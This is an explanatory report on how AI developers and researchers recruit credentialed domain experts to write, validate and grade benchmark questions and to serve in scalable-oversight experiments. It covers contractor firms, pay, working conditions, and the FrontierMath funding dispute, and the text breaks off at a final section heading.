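# Recruiting credentialed domain experts to oversee AI outputs

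## What domain experts do in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system's outputs are correct, safe or good enough to use. Anyone who makes that judgement is an overseer. Most adults can judge a recipe or a summary of a news story, but not outputs in medicine, law, mathematics or the sciences. For these fields, AI developers and academic researchers turn to credentialed experts, who have a degree, licence, post or publication record in the field that others can look up. Some of these experts take part in experiments on oversight itself. Others build hard-question datasets, which are sets of questions with recorded answers that only specialists, and perhaps strong models, can work out.

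*Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a chemistry question that shows how difficult this work can be. The question is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes and catalysts, and how altering the nitrogen atoms that bridge the ring affects their electrons, spectra and reactivity. The sample response printed with it has numbered headings and the right vocabulary, and it confidently explains how the ring's 18 shared electrons might become 20 or 22. A reader without chemistry training would probably accept it, but a chemist would notice that the question is about rings with 16 and 17 such electrons. A chemist would also notice that the response has electron-donating groups lowering the energy of the lowest empty orbital, when they normally raise it.

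Scoring that response requires a standard. The reference answer is the answer that a dataset records as correct. Ground truth is the label that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or an overseer. In most datasets the reference answer serves as ground truth, so researchers keep scoring against a mistaken reference answer until somebody finds the mistake.

### Four jobs

Developers and researchers want experts to do four things: write questions, validate reference answers, grade outputs (or write the criteria for others to grade by), and provide the benchmark against which other overseers are scored. The phthalocyanine question, which comes from a dataset that Wang, Lin and colleagues describe in *FrontierScience* (2026), involved all four.

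Forty-five scientists wrote the research half of that dataset. Each task had to resemble a subproblem from real research and take a researcher at least three to five hours. The scientist who wrote the task supplied a solution that would earn full credit. OpenAI then tested the drafts on its internal models and discarded or reworked those on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues expect this filter to bias the dataset against OpenAI's models relative to others.

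Validators are experts other than the author who check a question or its reference answer. At least two of them read each research question along with its solution and grading criteria. A question was dropped if its author and reviewer could not agree. A final group of experts reviewed what remained and chose 60 of more than 200 research questions for publication. OpenAI kept the others private so it could notice if models start doing suspiciously well on the public ones. Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known hard-question dataset, also has reviewers check its authors' work.

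This question is harder to grade than one with a single numerical answer because a good response runs to several pages. The experts therefore wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth ten points in total. On one item, a response earns a full point for describing how a sulphur-containing reagent joins four building blocks together and explaining why potassium or caesium ions lead to a different product than sodium ions do. Naming the reaction without the explanation earns half a point. On the six one-point items shown on OpenAI's page, the sample response received one full point, three half points and two zeros. The pass mark is seven, so the response would fail even with full marks on the rest of the rubric.

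OpenAI acknowledges that a human expert would ideally grade every response, but says this does not scale. Instead, experts put their judgement into the rubric in advance, and a model, GPT-5, applies it thousands of times.

The evidence so far favors having experts write the rubrics, although it would be even cheaper to have a model write them too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that automated judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones. The model-written criteria tended to overemphasize format and length. The survey also cites a controlled comparison in *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark whose rubrics come from working chemists, physicists, consultants and financiers. In that comparison, a model inflated the scores when it both wrote the rubric and did the scoring.

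Software can check some chemistry answers without a judge. In *ChemArgus* (2026), it compares molecular structures and computed values directly, and treats different notations for the same molecule as equivalent. A model grades only the explanations, point by point, and passes its low-confidence verdicts to people.

When GPT-5 grades the answers, it becomes an overseer that also needs checking, and experts' grades serve as the benchmark. Wang and colleagues state that model judgements "did not meaningfully differ from human judgments" under the rubric, a comparison that requires humans to have graded some of the same material. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and gives its automated judge expert assessments as worked examples before it scores anything. In both cases, the value of the machine's grades depends on the quality of the human ones.

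### Sandwiching

The same arrangement can test human overseers. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra noted that GPT-3, a language model of the time, contained more information about illness than most people who give advice online, yet by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra asked whether people with less medical knowledge than the model contained could get its best medical advice out of it, and how anyone would know if they had succeeded.

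Cotra's answer was to place the model between two groups of people, hence "sandwiching":

1. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group and less capable than the other, such as answering long questions in economics or physics.
2. Experts train a version of the model with their own demonstrations and feedback. This version is the reference.
3. Non-experts try to match it without the experts' help. They may use other models as assistants, split the problem into parts, or ask for explanations in simpler terms.
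4. The researchers compare the two results.

In a reply under the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that experts and their data must stay out of the non-experts' training process altogether. Sandwiching is practice for a time when no human knows more than the model, so it teaches nothing about that time if experts supply the answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then judge whether they are right. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

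Their own experiment was a simplified version. Ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long stories, and had five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each group answered 100 questions with the assistant and a separate 100 without it.

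| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Encouragingly, people using the assistant scored higher than either the assistant or people working alone. But no experts took part. The existing answer keys stood in for them, a relaxation that Bowman and colleagues call "labels in place of experts". The 90% in the bottom row is the score that MMLU's creators hypothesised for a committee of experts, not a measured result.

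On the MMLU questions where the pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. The participants could not have known this without the answer keys. Some had accepted false claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to check them.

Experiments that compare oversight techniques depend on the accuracy of the expert's labels. Suppose a fraction *e* of the labels in a four-option test are wrong, at random. An overseer who is right with probability *a* will then score *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/3, where the second term covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. Any real difference between two techniques shrinks by a factor of 1 − 4*e*/3. If one label in ten is wrong, a ten-point improvement is measured as 8.7 points, which is tolerable. If three in four are wrong, the factor is zero because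 the labels are no better than guesses, and every technique scores 25% regardless of its real accuracy.

Experts' errors do more harm when the model shares them than when they are random. Experts and models learn from much the same textbooks and papers, so they may share a misconception. On questions where they do, non-experts lose marks for catching the model's mistake and gain them for accepting it. A handful of these questions can make a worse technique look better, and no one could tell from the scores.

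Researchers still use this design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) builds on Bowman and colleagues with two more human studies under more realistic assumptions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software planning and measures success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production.

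### Three meanings of "expert"

Bowman and colleagues define the expert in a sandwiching experiment as someone who has all the skills or knowledge needed to oversee the task and will make a good-faith effort. Recruiters cannot observe these qualities directly, so they rely on proxies, and the word "expert" covers at least three different things.

One thing domain experts do in AI oversight is hold a credential, and credentials are easy to describe imprecisely. For example, Wang and colleagues write in one place that all the experts behind their research questions hold a relevant PhD, and in another that the group includes doctoral candidates, who do not have one yet.

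Another is acceptance by peers or by the public. *Pseudoexpertise*, a philosophical analysis, points out that experts need this recognition to help novices, who otherwise won't listen to them. But a person can have recognition without superior knowledge, so the two are separate conditions.

Another test of expertise is measurable accuracy. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes this as superior performance that can be reproduced, and contrasts it with an astrologer's reasoning, which can be consistent and even eloquent but has no link to performance. An astrologer in good standing would still pass a test of peer recognition among astrologers.

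In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) recorded the qualifications, experience and publications of 123 people working in medicine, ecology and related fields. They had the participants rate one another, then asked them factual questions with known answers. The peer ratings did not significantly predict whose answers were closest to the truth.

A participant can also be too accurate to count as a layperson without having been hired as an expert. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for this reason. The one excluded from the MMLU group scored 84% working alone, compared with 57% for the others, and beat the model. The researchers thought this person was unusually talented at trivia, though they could not fully rule out cheating.

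### When models outscore the specialists

Sandwiching requires people who know more than the model, and they have become hard to find for questions with short, fixed answers. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that leading models meet or exceed human performance on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. The science chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) adds that the best models beat the average of human chemists across the more than 2,700 questions of ChemBench. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models also do well on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, where they first reached the institute's PhD-level baseline in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% by late 2025.

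The expert scores used in comparisons with models are less certain than they look. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI gives the expert baseline as 70%, while R&D World, citing the AI Index, gives 81.2%. Models had passed 90% by the end of 2025, so they outscore experts on either baseline, but an eleven-point difference is large for a figure that people quote as the single expert score.

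A chemist who answers someone else's question unaided no longer sets a standard for the best models. But a chemist who scores below the model on an exam can still do useful work by spending a day checking a single reference answer against the literature and debating it with a second chemist. Demand for experts is therefore moving towards validating answers, writing rubrics for long pieces of work, and checking results that have no answer key, such as the AI-written proofs that small committees of mathematicians now review. Stanford HAI's report shows PhD experts scoring 83.5% on PaperArena, a test of research tasks, compared with 38.8% for the best AI agent, but the agents tested were 2025 systems, so the gap is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

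Cotra anticipated a point at which no human expert would outperform the model. In the post's appendix, Cotra argues that if a set of techniques has let weaker overseers match stronger ones across many fields, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as the model overtakes the best human. This is more a hope than a result, and it presupposes a long record of experiments in which the experts' labels were right.

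*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method that requires less knowledge from the expert. When a question crosses several specialities, a cardiologist may not know the right answer but can often tell that one option is definitely wrong. These judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy even if no one knows the correct answers, provided the experts are right about the options they rule out. If each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, a model that answers incorrectly will pick the excluded option a third of the time. A model that picks the excluded option on 5% of all questions therefore has an error rate of about 15%.

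## Contractor firms and freelance markets

AI developers buy much of their expert work from contractor firms, which recruit experts and sell their hours or the data they label. According to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who can train AI. Like Uber, they keep a large pool of independent contractors on call and pay them only when there is work. The experts often never find out which company wanted the work.

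### From request to label

Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. Its staff decide what data might help, such as hard questions with rubrics, and agree on a quantity and price with a contractor firm. The specification can be vague, because developers don't always know what data they need until they have trained a model on some of it. At this stage, a few managers at the firm know who the client is, but the experts haven't been chosen yet.

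The firm then advertises the work in listings that usually give the field, the rate and the kind of task, but not the client. In AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, for example, Mercor offers mineral exploration geophysicists $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models on real survey data. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Outside recruiters post on its behalf, so applicants may not know at first which contractor firm is recruiting them. One applicant clicked on a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles and landed on a Mercor page.

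The firm then interviews applicants, often using software. Mercor's applicants answer an automated interviewer's questions about their résumés on webcam. These interviews cost the firm very little, so it has no reason to limit them to the number of people it needs. One contractor applied for dozens of projects and got three. By this stage the firm has each applicant's name, face, voice and work history, although impostors can get past such checks. The client gets this information only if it asks, and the applicant still doesn't know who the client is.

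A successful applicant signs a contract, agrees to a background check and installs monitoring software. Projects have codenames, and managers refer only to "the client". The contract forbids contractors who work out the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement allows them to say little more about their work than that they supply expertise in some field to improve a leading lab's models.

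Onboarding can be very short. One contractor received an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a video call scheduled for 45 minutes later. New contractors join a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, where hundreds of people may already be working. They can see one another there, but not the client.

The task often has three parts: a request that someone might make of a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a rubric. Writing all three takes several hours. Developers sometimes want only requests that their current model gets wrong, which contractors call "stumpers". The most elaborate version is "world-building", in which a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants acts out a fictional company and produces a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team uses those files to write requests that a model working inside the fictional company gets wrong.

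Other contractors then grade the rubrics, use them to grade model outputs, or write reference answers to fit them. The firm can trace each piece of work to an account, but the people at one stage may never meet the people at the next. In FrontierScience, by contrast, the author and reviewer had to agree.

Finally, the firm delivers a batch and pauses the project while the developer finds out whether the data helps. The developer may order more, change the specification or go to another firm. If it decides it wants only organic chemists, the firm removes everyone else.

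The developer may learn very little about the experts who write its labels, depending on what it negotiates. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that a Mercor manager had enlisted close relatives as "experts" on Anthropic projects without Anthropic's knowledge. Only the contractor firm routinely knows both the expert and the client, so anyone who later wants to know who wrote the labels has to rely on its records.

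### The main firms in late 2026

Mercor gets the most press coverage. Three school friends founded it in 2023 to match software engineers in India with American companies, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, and it moved into AI training when developers began asking for experts. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's (2026) article on a data breach at the firm, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also wants Chinese developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia next year.

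In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that investors had put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. Foody also wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models.

Mercor's network of five million people is much larger than the number of experts it has reportedly recruited. Mercor states on its site that it pays out $4 million a day, which is 80 cents for each person in the network. Forbes put the number of experts it had recruited by April 2026 at 50,000, about 1% of the network. In its job adverts, Mercor gives a lower figure: more than 30,000 experts who together earn over $3 million a day. That is about $100 each, or roughly an hour's work at the average of more than $95 an hour that its site advertises.

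These figures come from different months, but that can't explain such a large gap. Most likely, millions of people have registered with Mercor, tens of thousands have worked for it, and most of those workers do so part-time or intermittently. A researcher who needs six specialists in phthalocyanine chemistry can't tell from these figures whether Mercor has them.

Scale AI, which recruits contractors through a platform called Outlier, claims a network of more than 700,000 people with bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees. That figure covers everyone in the network, not just those currently working, and includes both recent graduates and people qualified to peer-review research.

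Surge AI, whose contractors work through a site called DataAnnotation, advertises that its experts include Supreme Court litigators, partners from the consultancy McKinsey, and recording artists with platinum albums. It also supplied the laypeople in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, so a reader can't infer contractors' level of expertise from the name of the firm that supplied them. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge's 2025 valuation at $25 billion.

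Handshake AI's parent company had run a job site for students and graduates for over a decade, so it already had accounts for many recent graduates when it began recruiting experts. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake AI's annualised gross revenue from AI training rose from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. The existing accounts probably explain much of this growth, because they let Handshake contact recent physics PhDs, for example, directly, while a newer firm has to advertise and wait for applicants. They are less useful for recruiting surgeons or judges, who looked for their first jobs decades ago.

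Turing and micro1 rely on open adverts for particular roles. AITraining.jobs' *Medical Experts* lists contract work for American doctors at Turing and a general role evaluating chatbot responses at micro1. Turing is valued at $2.2 billion, much less than Surge.

The firms' networks also overlap. When a project at one firm stops, contractors sign up with others while they wait, so adding the networks together would count many people twice. A researcher who pays a second firm to validate the first firm's answers could also end up with the same expert reviewing their own work.

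Many people sign up because they have lost other work. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes Mercor's contractors as often unemployed and struggling. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with new advanced degrees facing a bad job market, and full-time workers who do it on the side. An unemployed PhD may well have more time to check an answer than a busy professor. But people who can start within the hour are unlikely to be representative of their profession, and in medicine or law a researcher may particularly want someone who currently practices.

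### What experts earn

Pay varies widely by field. The highest rates in the table below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The lowest come from Ngo's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025), which is about two consecutive Mercor projects.

| Role | Hourly rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
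| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mineral exploration geophysicist (Mercor) | $80–$90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Evaluator of chatbot responses (micro1) | $40–$70 | AITraining.jobs |
| Contractor on Mercor's Musen project | $21 | Ngo |
| Contractor on its successor, Nova | $16 | Ngo |

The first five rows are advertised rates, and an "up to" rate can be well above what a person is actually paid. None of the five shows how many hours of work a person gets. An attorney who works one afternoon at $400 an hour earns less than an evaluator who works steadily for a month.

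The bottom two rows are for work that requires no credential, such as tagging the contents of Instagram videos. Thousands of people did this work, so a firm's total headcount can include many contractors whom researchers would not call experts.

### Working conditions and the quality of labels

Contractor firms can close a project abruptly. On 11 November 2025 Mercor told the people working on Musen, a project for Meta, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". Musen employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, and one contractor recalled managers stressing that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year. Mercor then invited the workers to join Nova, where contractors found that the same job paid $5 an hour less. Mercor defended the move as offering "greater earning stability and consistent access to work".

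Better-paid work stops suddenly too. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes joining a project that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months. It provided about 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, and then ended one morning without notice, after roughly an eighth of the promised hours.

Some projects end because the models can now do the work. A linguist who wrote rubrics for a year used to submit three or four a week, each built on a question the model failed. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language, and the linguist was lucky to finish one rubric a week. In a passage excerpted on Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza expects each gig to last only until machines can imitate the work.

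Interruptions like these probably make labels worse. Experts need time to learn what "partially correct" means on a project, and when a team disperses, its replacements have to learn it from scratch. Experts with other sources of income also have good reason to turn down the next offer, and they may be the ones a developer most wants to keep.

In response to such complaints, Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many of the complainants had expected something more like a full-time job. Mercor also tells contractors that they choose when and how much to work. They are free to decline tasks, but on some projects managers announce new ones half an hour ahead and contractors rush to claim them before they run out, so anyone who waits for a convenient hour may find none left.

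Secrecy makes answers harder to grade, because the right grade can depend on who will read the answer. A doctor might pass an explanation of drug doses written for nurses but fail the same text if it were meant for parents. Contractors who don't know the client or the purpose have to ask the firm's managers, who may not know either. One experienced television producer who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". Two chemists who agree on an answer's chemistry may still grade it differently if they have different ideas of what the client wants.

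Secrecy also stops experts from building a reputation. A chemist who has graded a thousand answers accurately at one firm can't show this record to the next one. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues that this suits the labs because contractors who can't prove what they have done can't ask for more money. Each firm also has to find out for itself which experts are accurate.

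Mercor contractors install Insightful, a program that tracks their computer activity. The firm can deduct time that Insightful classes as unproductive, and the program prompts contractors who have not typed for a few minutes to say whether they were working. An expert who reads a printed paper or works through a derivation by hand will look idle. Some contractors switch the program off to read instructions or to finish a task that has run over, and work those minutes unpaid. As a result, the recorded time per label, and any study that quotes it, can understate how long the task took.

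The firms say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch contractors who use AI, which all the firms forbid. But tight time limits can encourage contractors to use it. One retail specialist began asking chatbots for help after the target time for writing a stumper fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nobody could write a good FrontierScience-style research question, solve it and write its rubric in three and a half hours.

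Former Mercor employees told Gazetteer SF that some teams stayed at their desks until two in the morning to finish incoherent projects on unrealistic deadlines. Hagberg responded that Mercor moves fast and is open about this with candidates. By early 2026, contractors had brought three class actions against Mercor, arguing that it controls their work too closely to call them independent. Surge and Scale had faced similar suits, and Scale was settling.

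These accounts are limited evidence about expert labels. Most come from writers, designers and other creative workers, most concern Mercor, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist. Nobody in them compared the accuracy of hurried and unhurried labels. A physicist paid $170 an hour may get clearer instructions and more time, because the firm would struggle to find another. Buyers can at least ask what the time target was and whether it changed during the project.

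### Hiring experts directly

A researcher can avoid the contractor firm by hiring on a freelance market such as Upwork. The researcher posts a job, reads the proposals, checks applicants' profiles and past ratings, and agrees on a price with each expert. The market handles payment and takes a fee. The researcher and expert communicate directly from the first message, so each knows who the other is, provided their profiles are accurate. The researcher has to set up any layers of review.

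Expert hours make up most of the budget on either route. If a team wants two validators to check each of 200 questions, at three hours per check, it needs 1,200 hours of expert time. The experts' pay comes to $114,000 at Mercor's advertised average of $95 an hour, $204,000 at the condensed matter physicist's rate, and $480,000 at the attorney's rate. A contractor firm adds its margin to this, and a freelance market adds its fee. Hiring directly is not cheaper once the team counts its own time.

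| | Contractor firm | Freelance market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Experts' pay plus the firm's margin | Experts' pay, a platform fee, and the researcher's time for recruiting and checking |
| Speed | Fast for large groups, because the firm keeps people on call | Workable for a dozen people, slow for hundreds |
| Control | The firm picks and replaces people and passes on questions | The researcher picks people, talks to them and can rehire them |
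| What a researcher can report | Whatever the contract entitles the researcher to know | Each person's stated qualifications, pay, hours and instructions |

For a developer that needs thousands of rubrics in a month, a contractor firm is the only practical choice. An oversight experiment usually needs far fewer people, and control matters more. If an expert's verdict looks odd, the researcher will want to ask that expert why. It also helps to have the same people back for a follow-up study six months later, because otherwise a change in results might only reflect a change of experts.

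Reporting matters most to those who read the study later, because "experts recruited through a contractor firm" could describe twenty specialists who each checked ten answers or one fatigued generalist who checked all 200. Researchers who use a firm can still keep better records than this. Bowman and colleagues hired through Surge and could see each participant's score.

A researcher who uses a firm should agree with it before work starts on which records it will provide. The most useful is a code for each expert, attached to every label that expert produces, which need not reveal the expert's name. The code lets the researcher see how many people took part, whether one of them did most of the work, and whose labels the others tend to reject. The contract should also require the firm to report each expert's speciality, the hourly pay, the time target and any replacements partway through.

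A researcher who hires experts directly has to vet them, which a firm would otherwise do, though not always well. Applicants describe their own abilities, and the obvious way to check is a short paid trial. But someone has to mark the trial, and a researcher who could reliably mark an answer about phthalocyanines would have less need to hire a chemist. Ratings from past clients help only if those clients could tell good chemistry from bad. In practice, the researcher needs one chemist they already have reason to trust before they can choose the others.

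## Academic networks, professional panels and research platforms

A researcher who needs one chemist they can trust usually starts with people they already know. They can email the chemistry department, ask a co-author for names, or write to people who have recently published on phthalocyanines. Colleagues know things that a CV doesn't show, such as how carefully a particular postdoc reads. PhD students, whom the DeepFact project recruited as its experts, are often the easiest to reach this way.

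Recruiting through academic networks is cheap, and the people involved know who the others are. But a department may have only one or two people in the right speciality. Chemists who trained under the same supervisor may share a misconception, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between strangers. A junior researcher may also hesitate to tell a professor that the professor's reference answer is wrong.

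Departments can supply many more people when software checks their work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recruited a couple of hundred Imperial College undergraduates a year to rewrite the undergraduate curriculum in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. Buzzard did not need to know which students to trust, because Lean rejects faulty proofs, though people still had to check that the code stated each theorem correctly. Most questions in medicine and law have no such software, so researchers have to find people whose judgement they can trust.

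### Commissioning mathematicians for FrontierMath

Researchers can also pay specialists by the finished piece of work instead of by the hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this to build FrontierMath, a dataset of hard mathematics questions. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that over 70 mathematicians contributed.

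A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* found job adverts in which Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A mathematician who spent two eight-hour days on a $500 problem would earn about $31 an hour, far less than the $170 an hour that contractor firms advertise for a physicist.

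In 2025 Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, and paid much more for it. Scientific American reports that a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and learned from it.

Epoch AI finished the problem set at a two-day meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. It paid for several dozen mathematicians to travel there, and each had to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. They then worked with colleagues in the closest specialities to make the problems harder for AI. Judges assessed the problems in their own fields and gave a prize for the best one. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, as the judge for topology. A contractor firm would struggle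 to match this because it would have to find several people in each narrow speciality and get them into the same room.

### The dispute over OpenAI's funding

OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all except a holdout set of 50. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only in time for when OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper without explaining who owned the problems or could see the solutions.

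The LessWrong post objected that Epoch had asked contributors to sign nondisclosure agreements and keep problems out of email and online editors, but had not told them about OpenAI. The post's author believed most people had assumed that only Epoch would have the questions and answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch's formal statement describes a narrower restriction, acknowledging that the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. Besiroglu also admitted that Epoch had told some mathematicians about lab funding but not others, so it could probably have told all of them at least that much.

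Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When a commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing, a contributing mathematician doubted it would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether it had kept the promise, and developers often train on data without noticing. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems. It can test many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test their finished models.

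Some commenters doubted that the harm was serious. One asked why a few hundred more problems would matter to a company that already had a vast supply. Another guessed that the public benefited more from knowing what models can do than it lost from any speed-up in AI development.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's reported score of 25% was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Glazer's comment and Epoch's formal statement both say that Epoch was still preparing the holdout set for that test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* instead reports that Epoch had kept a separate set private all along, which is how Besiroglu's first reply reads.

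Using a holdout set to make a score more credible doesn't help a mathematician who would have turned down the job had they known who was paying. Epoch apologised, contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future ones about funding and data access before they started. On its page for the Berkeley meeting, Epoch names OpenAI as the funder and explains what OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* opens with a note that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control.

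Epoch AI has also changed its ownership arrangements, and its *About FrontierMath* describes a newer set of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch alone owns. Working mathematicians propose the problems, three named academics review them, and a program checks each proposed solution. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to anyone, mainly to cover what it pays mathematicians. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so Epoch still receives money from a developer it tests, though any competitor can buy access on the same terms.

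The original problems can still provide an independent test if the developer never sees them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch's staff typed Tier 4 problems into another developer's system and collected the answers themselves. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

### Errors in the commissioned problems

That score is in doubt because many of the problems were faulty. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June.

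| | Problems before the audit | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical", since a single mistake can invalidate a problem that has one final answer. If every Tier 4 error made the reference answer wrong, a perfect system could have scored only about 62% on the old version, so 48% would be a much stronger result than it appears. All models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed similar.

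Epoch AI had already found a few errors one at a time. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had misstated a public problem and that several models had been giving the right answer to the misstated version.

The $7,500 reward may also have attracted flawed problems. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the author gets paid. But Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of errors than the other tiers, so there is no sign that the reward raised the overall error rate.

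The specialists who wrote FrontierMath's problems knew their subjects about as well as anyone Epoch could have hired, but about four in ten of the problems still had errors. A team that can afford one more expert would often do better to have that person rework existing answers than write new questions.

### What attracts academics and what deters them

Academics often accept work that pays less than they could earn elsewhere because it offers something else they want, most obviously authorship. A paper can help them get a job or a promotion, unlike hours worked under a contractor firm's codename. Humanity's Last Exam offered both authorship and prizes in its open call for questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 open problems that Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked from 652 on a public list. Because Bloom is a co-author, readers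 know whose judgment shaped the selection and whom to ask about it.

Experts also take part out of interest. The Berkeley meeting gave mathematicians a weekend with colleagues in their own field and a chance to see whether a model could handle a technique they had spent years on. Some contributors may also have wanted to warn the public. LessWrong commenters thought that some had joined FrontierMath to help detect dangerous capabilities early. That would explain why the news about OpenAI upset people so much, since the same problems could help a developer reach those capabilities sooner.

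Secrecy deters many of the same people. A mathematician who gives a good problem to a private dataset can't publish it, set it for students or email a co-author about it. Secrecy can also make ordinary academic work seem sinister. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) criticizes the Epoch meeting but rejects reports that it was "secret" in any clandestine sense.

Experts may also worry that they are training a system to compete with them. A promise not to train on their work helps only if they believe it, and the FrontierMath contributor quoted above did not think even a written promise would be very reassuring.

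Employers can also be an obstacle, since many universities and hospitals require staff to get permission for outside paid work. Lawyers' best examples come from real cases, which they have no right to hand over. Academics who take research money from one AI company may be unable to work for another. It is best to ask about these restrictions before the expert writes anything, because the dataset owner may otherwise have to delete questions that the expert had no right to sell.

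### Screening professionals for GDPval

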